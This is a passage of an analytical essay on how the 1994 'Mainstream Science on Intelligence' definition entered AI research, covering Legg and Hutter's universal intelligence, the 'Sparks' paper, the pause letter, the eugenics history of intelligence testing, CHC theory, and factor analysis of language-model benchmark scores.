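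*Echoes of the Past* (Feldman, 2014) recounts a collective letter from the other side, in which 143 scientists wrote to the *New York Times Book Review* to criticize *A Troublesome Inheritance*, where the journalist Nicholas Wade argued for genetic explanations of differences between societies. The letter had almost three times as many signatories as Gottfredson's, but neither count can replace an experiment that separates genetic from environmental causes. Plant breeders compare two stocks by growing both in the same field. The equivalent for people would be to raise children from both groups in environments that were alike in every relevant way, including how strangers treated them, which no researcher can arrange. Schraiber and Edge add that even a perfectly controlled comparison would reveal the genetic difference only in the environment tested, and that the difference might shrink or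 reverse in another.

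## How the statement's definition reached AI papers and the 2023 pause letter

In June 2007 the AI researchers Legg and Hutter published *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the largest such collection they knew of. It lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The 1994 statement's definition is fifth in the first group, under the label "Common statement with 52 expert signatories", and Gottfredson's name appears only in the list of references. The psychologists' section includes the two-word definition "cognitive ability", from Herrnstein and Murray's *The Bell Curve*.

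The collection also includes Wikipedia's definition from October 2006, a list of capacities that starts with "to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly". The statement lists the same four in the same order, so it seems likely that a Wikipedia editor adapted them from it. If so, anyone could already pick up Gottfredson's wording without knowing where it came from.

### From 71 definitions to one

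Legg and Hutter looked for recurring features in the definitions. Many treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with an environment. Many also connect it with success at some goal, and with adapting when goals or surroundings change. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

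Other AI researchers had already defined intelligence in similar terms. In 1995 David Fogel called a system intelligent if it adapts its behaviour "to meet goals in a range of environments", and in 2006 Ben Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Both definitions are in the collection, and both are closer to Legg and Hutter's sentence than anything in the 1994 statement, whose list of abilities doesn't mention goals or environments.

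In December 2007, Legg and Hutter published a longer paper, *Universal Intelligence*, which gives their definition a mathematical form. They derive the verbal definition from only ten others, including those of Binet, the test designer David Wechsler, Robert Sternberg and the American Psychological Association's task force. The 1994 statement is not among the ten, but they quote it later, along with several other definitions that they compare with their own. They explain that the statement lists mental abilities, whereas they define intelligence by what such abilities achieve. By their definition, a machine that reached its goals through capacities no human has would still count as intelligent.

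Legg and Hutter rely on the statement more heavily in their introduction. They cite it for the claim that scientists broadly agree on what intelligence is and how to measure it, and again for the claim that standard tests all measure roughly the same thing. They also cite *The Bell Curve* and *The Mismeasure of Man*, Stephen Jay Gould's attack on intelligence testing, for the remark that it is hard to tell whether a test partly reflects its maker's race, sex, culture or class. They mention this controversy without taking a side.

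They also write that the statement "obviously represents a fairly mainstream perspective" because 52 experts signed it. That conclusion is too quick, since the 1997 article they cite also reports that 48 experts refused to sign, though only a minority of them did so because of the statement's content.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter turn their sentence into mathematics by describing an agent and an environment that take turns sending each other signals. The agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, chooses an action, and then receives the next observation and reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

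An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is its expected reward in every possible environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

Here π is the agent. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random digits almost certainly require a program nearly as long as the string itself. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

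The following invented example has three environments and two agents, a specialist and a learner. The specialist plays one complicated game perfectly and can do nothing else. The learner picks up simple patterns but cannot play the game.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Simple | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.4 |
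| Complicated game | 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores about 0.00000095. The learner scores 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.03125 × 0.4 = 0.0875, about 90,000 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning program.

### Does the formula need psychometrics?

Nothing in the formula comes from the study of human test scores. It contains no population average, standard deviation or heritability. Legg and Hutter reject IQ as a model because an IQ only places someone within a group, and the group of existing machines keeps changing. The formula also doesn't depend on the positive correlations between abilities that underlie Spearman's general factor. It still gives a score to each of the two agents in the table, although the one that is better at the complicated game is worse at everything else.

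Legg and Hutter do refer to intelligence tests at one point, when they explain why simple environments should count for more. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, and illustrate it with a typical test question. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. Testers accept only 10, so they evidently think it intelligent to prefer the simpler rule. The test question only illustrates the principle, since the weights themselves come from the mathematical theory of prediction and don't depend on IQ tests.

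The formula's history also suggests that it did not depend on the 1994 statement. Hutter had already described AIXI, an ideal agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, and had constructed a way of ranking other agents to match it. Universal intelligence is derived from that ranking, and AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter published a short description of the measure in 2005. They needed to justify calling it "intelligence", because a reader could accept all of the mathematics and still deny that it had anything to do with intelligence. They used the psychologists' definitions for this, and those ten definitions are enough without the 1994 statement.

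Kenny Easwaran raises a better objection to the formula in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He points out that a high score means doing well on average under one particular distribution of problems. Unless that distribution is objectively correct, which many philosophers would deny, he does not see how anything could be universally intelligent. Legg and Hutter partly anticipated this. Complexity depends on the programming language, but they note that switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable choice. Even so, a change of ten bits alters a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could easily change which of two agents scores higher.

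Nobody could use the formula to rank human groups, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed exactly, and Legg and Hutter say they do not know how well a person would score. They suggest that some learning programs might do better than people, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. The one thing the formula clearly shares with IQ is the assumption that everyone or everything can be ranked on a single scale, which critics of AGI attack on other grounds.

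### The "Sparks" paper

In March 2023 a team at Microsoft Research led by Sébastien Bubeck released "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper about GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model at the time. The team reported that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and took this as the first signs of AGI.

Bubeck's team began their introduction with the 1994 statement, writing that "a group of 52 psychologists" had tried to capture the essence of intelligence that year by signing a broad definition. The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, read out these opening lines in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, an episode of their podcast about exaggerated claims for AI (Bender and Hanna, 2023).

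Bender had found the reference near the end of the paper, in a passage about the need for a more robust definition of intelligence, and then again in the introduction. She followed it to a copy of Gottfredson's article on the University of Delaware's website. The statement opens with complaints about what commentators had said since *The Bell Curve* came out, so she assumed that psychologists were about to disown the book, until she reached points 7 and 8, which compare racial groups.

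Bubeck's team could have seen from a glance at the signatures that not all the signatories were psychologists. Bender and Hanna also mistakenly describe them all as psychologists, so the mistake is poor evidence of how carefully anyone had read the rest of the statement.

Two years later, Bender and Hanna (2025) wrote in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their book *The AI Con*, that they had told Bubeck about the statement's context and contents, and that he and his co-authors "quickly scrubbed" the citation and the definition from the paper. Only the critics' account is available here, but it is more believable because it gives credit to people whose work they otherwise attack. The passage was apparently still in the paper on 7 April, when they recorded the podcast, so it probably remained there for at least two weeks.

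Removing the passage did not affect the experiments or GPT-4's answers. The problem was calling those answers signs of general intelligence, which Bender criticized on the podcast without appealing to history. A bar exam is supposed to show whether a person has the knowledge that a lawyer needs, and she argued that nobody had shown it measures anything comparable in a language model. Deleting Gottfredson's definition did not resolve this objection, and keeping it would not have either, since it lists reasoning and planning but gives no way to detect them in a machine. According to Bender and Hanna, the revised paper has only a preliminary definition, with no support from psychology.

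Bender and Hanna read the statement itself less carefully. They quote two sentences from it, which say that genes contribute more than environment to IQ differences among individuals and that IQs become fairly stable during childhood, and describe them as claims about "inherent hierarchies of racial intelligence". Neither sentence is about race, and point 22 warns against extending such findings to differences between groups. Points 7 and 8 would have supported their description better.

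### Was there no other source?

Bender and Hanna also write that Bubeck and his colleagues "had no other source to cite for a definition of intelligence". Taken literally, this is false. Legg and Hutter's collection, by then sixteen years old, offered 70 alternatives, including one from the American Psychological Association's task force. To avoid psychology altogether, Bubeck and his colleagues could have quoted Fogel, Goertzel or François Chollet, an AI researcher who in 2019 defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

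Bender and Hanna may have meant something else, since they go on to say that discussions of intelligence are "race science all the way down". On that view, every alternative would be tainted too. Many of the psychologists in the collection do belong to the history of eugenics, including Terman, Yerkes and Jensen, and Wechsler borrowed heavily from the Stanford-Binet and the army's Alpha test for his own. But the collection also includes Binet, who wanted to teach the children he tested. Fogel's definition is about systems that adapt and contains no claim about people. To show that it is race science, a critic would have to identify a specific link, and Bender and Hanna do not.

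### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter about the dangers of AI, dated 22 March 2023 on its website. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The website now shows 31,810 signatures.

The second paragraph of the letter begins by asserting that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". A note to that sentence cites the "Sparks" paper and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The note does not specify a version of "Sparks", but given the date, the letter's authors almost certainly used one that still opened with Gottfredson's definition. Bender pointed this out on the podcast and described the letter's references as a mixture of papers without peer review, circular citations and "pointers out into just flat out eugenics".

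Two references connect the letter with the 1994 statement. Bubeck's team took a description of intelligence from the statement, and the letter cites their "Sparks" paper for a finding about GPT-4 rather than for that description. Bender and Hanna, who were looking for claims about race or heredity, do not report any in the "Sparks" paper, and the letter contains none. Even if every group average in the statement were wrong by 20 points, GPT-4's test results would be the same, and the sentence in the letter would be no more or less accurate.

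"Flat out eugenics" is also too strong a description of the statement, because its links to eugenics are through its signatories and their funding, not through any policy it proposes. In another note, the letter mentions eugenics, alongside human cloning, as an example of a dangerous technology that society has halted.

Most of the people who signed the letter probably had nothing to do with its references. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused groups. Other signatories learned of it only when the staff asked them to sign.

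The letter stated that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and the first work it cited for this was a 2021 paper that Bender had co-written. She protested that the paper was about large language models and did not discuss human-competitive intelligence at all. The letter credited this paper with more than it contained, whereas it used one finding from "Sparks" and omitted the rest.

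A widely read paper that opens with the 1994 statement also sends new readers to it and makes it look more like the accepted authority on intelligence. Readers who come for the definition find 24 other points, several of them about race, under the title "Mainstream Science on Intelligence." This effect on the statement's reputation is a better reason for concern than any influence the statement supposedly had on the letter.

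### How such a reference gets through

Hanna attributes the "Sparks" citation to convenience. She does not think that computer scientists who import ideas from psychology are necessarily committed to them. They need something from a neighbouring field that looks scientific, and intelligence research offers numbers and a large literature. The statement is particularly convenient because it has a quotable one-sentence definition and 52 signatures.

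Those signatures are attractive because AI researchers have no agreed definition of their own. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that experts in different fields understand AGI differently, and reports the complaint that AI researchers are often "overconfident" when they talk about intelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists an "illusion of consensus" among six traps that talk about AGI makes worse. A definition that appears to come from a whole profession can easily add to that illusion.

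In a reference list, "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", from a journal called *Intelligence*, looks like a review of the evidence. The subtitle identifies it as an editorial with 52 signatories but doesn't mention *The Bell Curve* or race. An author who copies the definition from another paper may never open the article.

Bubeck's team released their paper without peer review, which Bender and Hanna count against it, but reviewers might well have let the reference pass. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* with its references to Gottfredson intact. Specialists in intelligence would have been even less likely to object, because many of them accept the definition. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) quote it in *Defining intelligence*, which appeared in the same journal that reprinted the statement, and add that more experts have endorsed it since.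 A historian of psychology might have objected, but journals seldom ask historians to review papers about language models.

Gignac and Szodorai nevertheless reject the definition on scientific grounds. They think it merely lists examples of mental abilities and leaves out what those abilities have in common. This is slightly unfair, because they omit the definition's disputed opening words, which describe a single general capability that involves these abilities "among other things". They instead define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a new goal by perceiving and thinking, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in a system that uses algorithms. They find Legg and Hutter's definition similar to theirs but fault it for not requiring the goals to be new, since a system that has practised a task may show only what they call "artificial achievement".

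The correction to "Sparks" could not spread the way the definition had. Bubeck's team changed only their own paper, so authors who find the definition in Legg and Hutter's collection, in Gignac and Szodorai's article or on a website have no reason to hear about the change. Legg and Hutter invited readers to send in more definitions, but a list of that kind has no place for a note on a definition's history. When a journal retracts an article, databases can attach a warning that later authors will see, but the objection to Gottfredson's article concerns its context and its other claims, which are not ordinary grounds for retraction.

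Almost three years after the "Sparks" paper, Ma and Narayanan (2026) took one of the five "established definitions" examined in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* from Gottfredson's article. They argue that an AI system needs symbols consistently connected to something outside it, but doesn't need a body. They extract four requirements for intelligence from the definitions: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. Only the last is in Gottfredson's list, and the American Psychological Association's task force also named it. Ma and Narayanan could therefore have dropped the reference without changing their argument, much as Bubeck's team did.

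### Definitions of AGI in 2025 and 2026

Most recent definitions of AGI do not use the statement. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI has already arrived. Daily Nous reports that they start from the common idea of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They think people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour and conversation, and that the same evidence should count for machines. This definition relies on a comparison with people, so it needs neither a list of abilities nor a theory of intelligence. It leaves open which tasks count as cognitive, and some philosophers who commented on the Daily Nous post complained that Chen and his colleagues excluded bodily skills when it suited them.

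Other papers draw on the many existing alternatives. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) repeats definitions by Sternberg and by the AI researchers Hideyuki Nakashima and Peter Voss, all of which appear in Legg and Hutter's collection. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers the view that intelligence is the ability to solve complex problems, and cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among its sources. The paper avoids Gottfredson's article but still draws on psychometrics, since its evidence for this view includes the finding that people who score well on IQ tests also tend to do well on tests of complex problem-solving.

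The most elaborate recent proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), calls an AI system an AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". The paper does not cite the 1994 statement, but it does cite Legg and Hutter as well as Gignac and Szodorai. It takes its list of such an adult's abilities from CHC theory, a model that psychologists built from more than a century of human test results. If all those results turned out to be wrong, the 2025 definition would lose the basis for its list, while Legg and Hutter's formula would be unaffected.

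## From the general factor of intelligence to scores for AI systems

The CHC theory that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on came out of factor analysis, a method that explains the correlations among many measures by a few unobserved variables. Charles Spearman, who invented the method, later imagined requiring a minimum level of intelligence for parenthood. Researchers now also apply factor analysis to the test results of language models, where it has the same weakness as with people, because quite different causes can produce identical correlations.

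### Spearman's one-factor model

Spearman supposed that a person's score on any mental test has two parts. One comes from the general factor, g, which helps on every test, and the other from an ability that only this test requires:

score on test i = aᵢ × g + specific part

Here scores and g are in standard units, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test's loading, aᵢ, is its correlation with g. The specific parts don't correlate with g or with one another, so two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

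Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, shape puzzles 0.6 and memory for digits 0.5. The correlations are then as follows.

| | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shape puzzles | | | 0.30 |

A researcher sees only these six correlations and has to work backwards to the loadings. Spearman noticed that four tests form two pairs in three different ways, and that if there is a single factor, multiplying the two correlations must give the same result each time:

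0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

These products, called tetrad products, are equal because each contains all four loadings exactly once (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). The loadings can also be calculated from the correlations. For vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of that is the loading, 0.8.

If vocabulary and arithmetic also shared another influence, such as good schooling, their correlation might be 0.66. The first product would then be 0.198, and the products would no longer be equal. Real test results often show this kind of inequality, which is why psychologists added further factors below g or in place of it.

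In the example, g accounts for 43.5 per cent of the variance in scores, which is the average of the squared loadings. Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance. That sum includes some of each test's specific part, so it would capture about 57 per cent here. Percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

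### Other causes of the same correlations

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to generate test scores that met Spearman's condition without any general factor. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent abilities, that each test draws on a random sample of them, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

His model reproduces the table above exactly. Suppose there are 10,000 small abilities, of which vocabulary uses 6,400, arithmetic 4,900, shape puzzles 3,600 and digit memory 2,500. If the samples are random, vocabulary and arithmetic should have 3,136 abilities in common. Their correlation is this overlap divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900:

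3,136 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56

Puzzles and digit memory have 900 in common, and 900 ÷ 3,000 = 0.30. The other four correlations also match, so the tetrad products agree. Factor analysis would produce a general factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, although nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to it.

Abilities that strengthen one another as a child develops would have the same effect. A larger vocabulary helps a child follow arithmetic lessons, for example, and arithmetic may train attention. If four abilities start from independent endowments of equal variance, and each gains one-seventh of the level of each of the others, every pair correlates at 0.43, just as if all four tests had a loading of 0.655 on a single factor. With suitably unequal gains, this model also reproduces the six correlations in the table.

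Factor analysis can show that one common cause would explain the data, but not that such a cause exists. Other evidence, such as the effects of training, might show whether it does. If abilities strengthen one another, teaching a child one of them should eventually improve the rest, whereas in Spearman's model, training an ability that only one test requires should improve only that test.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates two meanings of g that writers often confuse. Psychometric g is the positive correlation between mental tests, a statistical regularity found in many different populations that almost nobody disputes. Psychological g is a proposed mental capacity that causes this regularity, and Thomson's followers deny that it exists.

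Both sides of the dispute had links to eugenics. Thomson, the leading critic of a single general factor, gave the Eugenics Society's Galton Lecture in 1946.

### Cattell's two kinds of intelligence

Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman in London, proposed in the early 1940s that g was really two abilities. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to solve new problems, such as finding the rule behind a series of unfamiliar shapes. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill that people build up by using their fluid intelligence. The two change differently with age. Scores on unfamiliar puzzles usually peak in early adulthood and then fall, while vocabulary keeps growing for decades.

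Cattell also thought that fluid intelligence was closer to what people inherit. This part of his theory has held up badly. The Flynn effect, the twentieth-century rise in average scores, was largest on tests of fluid reasoning, which he expected the environment to affect least. Psychologists could drop his view about heredity and keep the distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence, which also rests on how abilities change with age.

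Cattell advocated eugenics for about sixty years. In the 1930s, with a fellowship from Britain's Eugenics Society, he wrote a book warning that the nation's intelligence was falling. In books published in 1972 and 1987, he set out "Beyondism", a morality he wanted to derive from the theory of evolution. He held that the highest good was evolutionary progress, and that nations should act as separate experiments in genes and culture, competing so that the better ones would spread. He thought outside help for failing societies interfered with this. He coined the word "genthanasia" for phasing out such a society through birth control and education, without killing anyone.

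In 1997 the American Psychological Foundation chose Cattell for a gold medal for lifetime achievement, which it planned to present at the American Psychological Association's convention that August. Critics objected, citing Beyondism and passages from the 1930s in which he had praised Germany's eugenic laws. The foundation postponed the award shortly before the ceremony and set up a committee to examine the charges. Cattell, who was 92, replied in an open letter that he abhorred racism and believed only in voluntary eugenics, and he withdrew his name. He died in February 1998, and the committee never gave a verdict.

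His defence addressed only the part of the complaint about coercion. A programme under which entire societies disappear for the sake of evolution is objectionable even if nobody in them dies early. His politics were relevant to the committee's decision about whether to honour him for his life's work, but they are not relevant to whether vocabulary and puzzle-solving change differently with age, which anyone can check by testing people.

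### How CHC theory came together

John Horn, a former doctoral student of Cattell's, tested the distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence in the 1960s and found it too coarse. He added other broad abilities, including visual processing, auditory processing, memory and speed. He also came to reject g, because he thought the evidence pointed to several abilities with no single common cause.

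In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll, an American psychologist with no known record of eugenic advocacy, reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results that other researchers had collected over some sixty years. He sorted the factors he found into three levels. Narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, many of which resemble Cattell's and Horn's, are in the middle, and Carroll kept g at the top.

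In the late 1990s, test designers merged the two schemes into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. Horn and Carroll still disagreed after the merger about whether g exists. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), nearly all major IQ tests have since adopted the CHC approach.

Cattell and Carroll both signed the 1994 statement. (The Horn who signed it is Joseph Horn, a different psychologist.) CHC theory is a eugenics-linked source because Cattell advocated eugenics. Carroll's signature does not add a link, because the statement proposed no eugenic policy. The theory only classifies abilities, and Carroll's data came from hundreds of studies by people with many different aims.

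### "A Definition of AGI"

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities of CHC theory into ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of an "AGI Score". A system that scores 100 per cent counts as an AGI. The table lists one task from each domain and the points two OpenAI models earned in the current version of the paper.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
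| General knowledge | Earn top marks in school examinations in two sciences | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition problems in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the missing piece of a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a film from the previous weekend | 0 | 0 |
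| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5 scored 58 per cent, a figure some responses still quote. In October 2025 the authors thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year. That year has passed, but the project's website lists no later model, so the published scores are for systems that newer ones surpassed long ago.

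The authors say that they test AI systems with the "gauntlet of cognitive batteries used to test people", but this is only partly accurate. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the piece that completes a grid of patterns, does come from psychology. The authors keep two private sets and present each one both in pictures and in words. For each format, a system earns 1 point if it reaches the 50th percentile of a human comparison group and 2 points if it reaches the 90th. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting changes without warning, is worth another point. But the system can earn its points for arithmetic by correctly answering more than 95 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of word problems that AI researchers wrote to test language models. For general knowledge, it takes American school examinations and has to recognise popular songs.

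The pass marks are also higher than the definition's phrase "a well-educated adult" implies. Full marks require competition-level geometry, multivariable calculus and a score in the top tenth on Raven's matrices, among other things. Few graduates could manage all of that. The authors acknowledge that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every area tested. A system could therefore match most well-educated adults and still fall short of their threshold for AGI.

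The profile is more informative than the total. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because neither could store new information from one conversation to the next. The authors describe how developers hide this weakness by giving a model very long texts to work from, which lets it consult the record of earlier work without having learned anything. They warn that a system with an overall score of 90 per cent and no such memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

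In its main text, "A Definition of AGI" covers CHC theory's past in one sentence, describing the theory as a synthesis of over a century of factor analysis. It calls CHC "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence" and cites two papers on the theory's strengths and limitations. It does not mention eugenics. It cites Carroll's 1993 book but nothing by Cattell or Horn. It also cites Arthur Jensen, a Pioneer Fund grantee, for a comparison between general intelligence and the horsepower of an engine, but the comparison does not affect the scoring.

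### Objections to the scoring

Most published responses accept the ten domains but dispute how to combine them. Fourati objects that a simple average lets a strength in one domain make up for a total failure in another. He calculates several kinds of average, some of which penalise low scores much more heavily, and combines them into one figure. GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent on this combined measure.

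His argument against the simple average is sound, but his numbers depend heavily on how he treats zeros. One of his averages is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make the whole result zero, so he replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. With GPT-5's current scores, this gives a geometric mean of 15 per cent. Using one-hundredth of full marks instead would give 39 per cent, and nothing about GPT-5 determines which replacement is right. He also points out that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, but this is weak support because the two percentages come from unrelated scales.

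Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights, a system that cannot learn from experience is penalised no more than one that is merely slow. He proposes weighting each ability mostly by how strongly it loads on g in people. In his illustrative set, reasoning counts for 14 per cent and speed for 6. However, the set also cuts the weight of long-term memory storage from 10 per cent to 7, and it raises GPT-5's current score from 57 to 64 per cent even though GPT-5 cannot learn from experience. His other proposal, to retest a system after a delay to see whether its abilities persist, tests for that defect more directly.

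Hendrycks and colleagues weighted abilities equally because they did not know which ones matter most in a machine. They did not use human loadings because fluid reasoning, which predicts people's performance on many other mental tasks, need not do so, they point out, for AI systems. Of all the choices in their paper, equal weighting depends least on the psychology of g.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) distinguishes CHC theory from its new use in scoring AI. He observes that psychologists developed the theory with no stake in whether a machine counts as intelligent, whereas the score's authors chose the tests, weights and pass marks for AI at their own discretion. He adds that a century of experience with human test-takers cannot show that a test measures the same ability in a machine. This is a serious problem for the score. Repeating a string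 of digits strains a person's working memory, and the length they can manage predicts other things about them. Neither is true of a pocket recorder, which can repeat digits for hours.

### Looking for g in language models

If AI systems had something like g, a model that did well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) would tend to do well on others. Several teams have checked whether this happens, treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests.

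Studies that compare language models' scores across benchmarks usually find strong positive correlations. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 models on 12 benchmarks in 2024. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the general factor in their results accounts for 65.6 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Results vary with the tests, though. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds one general factor, but notes that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

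To see how the pattern changed over time, Krakauer collected the results of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, and the first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in those scores. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60 per cent.

Much of this has an ordinary explanation. Developers build each new model to beat the last, so later models do better than earlier ones at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77 per cent. Models also learn from much the same text on the internet, and developers tune them for well-known benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which models' abilities correlate highly with the amount of computation used to train them. A factor that mostly reflects computing budgets is useful for forecasting, but it isn't a mental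 faculty of the models.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has since weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among models from September 2024 onwards. Companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer at the start of that later period, and he takes the drop as a sign that models are specialising. But the later group contains only four models, and he grants that this is too few to establish a second factor. The benchmarks could also explain the drop, because once every model scores close to full marks, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which does not correlate across benchmarks.

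He also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as evidence of specialised abilities that the general factor had masked. But when five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it makes each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so the correlations between tests average about −0.25 regardless of the models' abilities. The stronger evidence for specialisation is that two pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively: advanced mathematics with graduate-level science, and simple word problems with programming.

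Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what they found achievement rather than intelligence, because most benchmarks test knowledge and practised skills. In Cattell's terms, nearly everything these studies measure is closer to crystallised than to fluid intelligence, so even a very strong general factor would not show that models can handle problems unlike any in their training.

### Values and unproven causes

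Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that AI researchers who borrow g also take on two problems, one of which is that its cause is unproven. Some researchers assume that g explains human performance and then look for its equivalent in machines, using a method that cannot distinguish a common cause from Thomson's overlapping abilities. The findings on language models support this criticism, since training data and computing budgets can produce a general factor on their own.

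"Intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "healthy" or "open-minded". Calling someone intelligent describes what they can do and also praises it, so whoever decides which abilities count as intelligence also decides which ones deserve praise. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) make the same point about IQ tests and AI benchmarks in *Making Intelligence*. Both require someone to choose the tasks, weight them and decide what a good score should predict. Psychologists often defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict success at school and work, but this counts in the tests' favour only because people value that success.

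One reply is to treat g only as a summary of how someone did on a set of tests, much as an average temperature summarises a month of weather without causing it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and allow that it may answer the complaint about causes. It does not fully answer the complaint about values, because a summary still depends on what goes into it. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, test only in English and include American popular culture. They could have chosen otherwise in each case, and they acknowledge this about language, culture and weights.

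A second reply is that CHC theory does not depend on any one person's values. Carroll's data came from hundreds of separate studies, and Horn, who did as much as anyone to extend Cattell's list, rejected Spearman's general factor. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Cattell's politics shaped the results, but it is less convincing as evidence that the theory is neutral, because researchers who disagree about much else may still use the same kinds of test. If nearly all of them test schoolchildren and students with short questions that have one right answer, hundreds of studies will have the same gaps.

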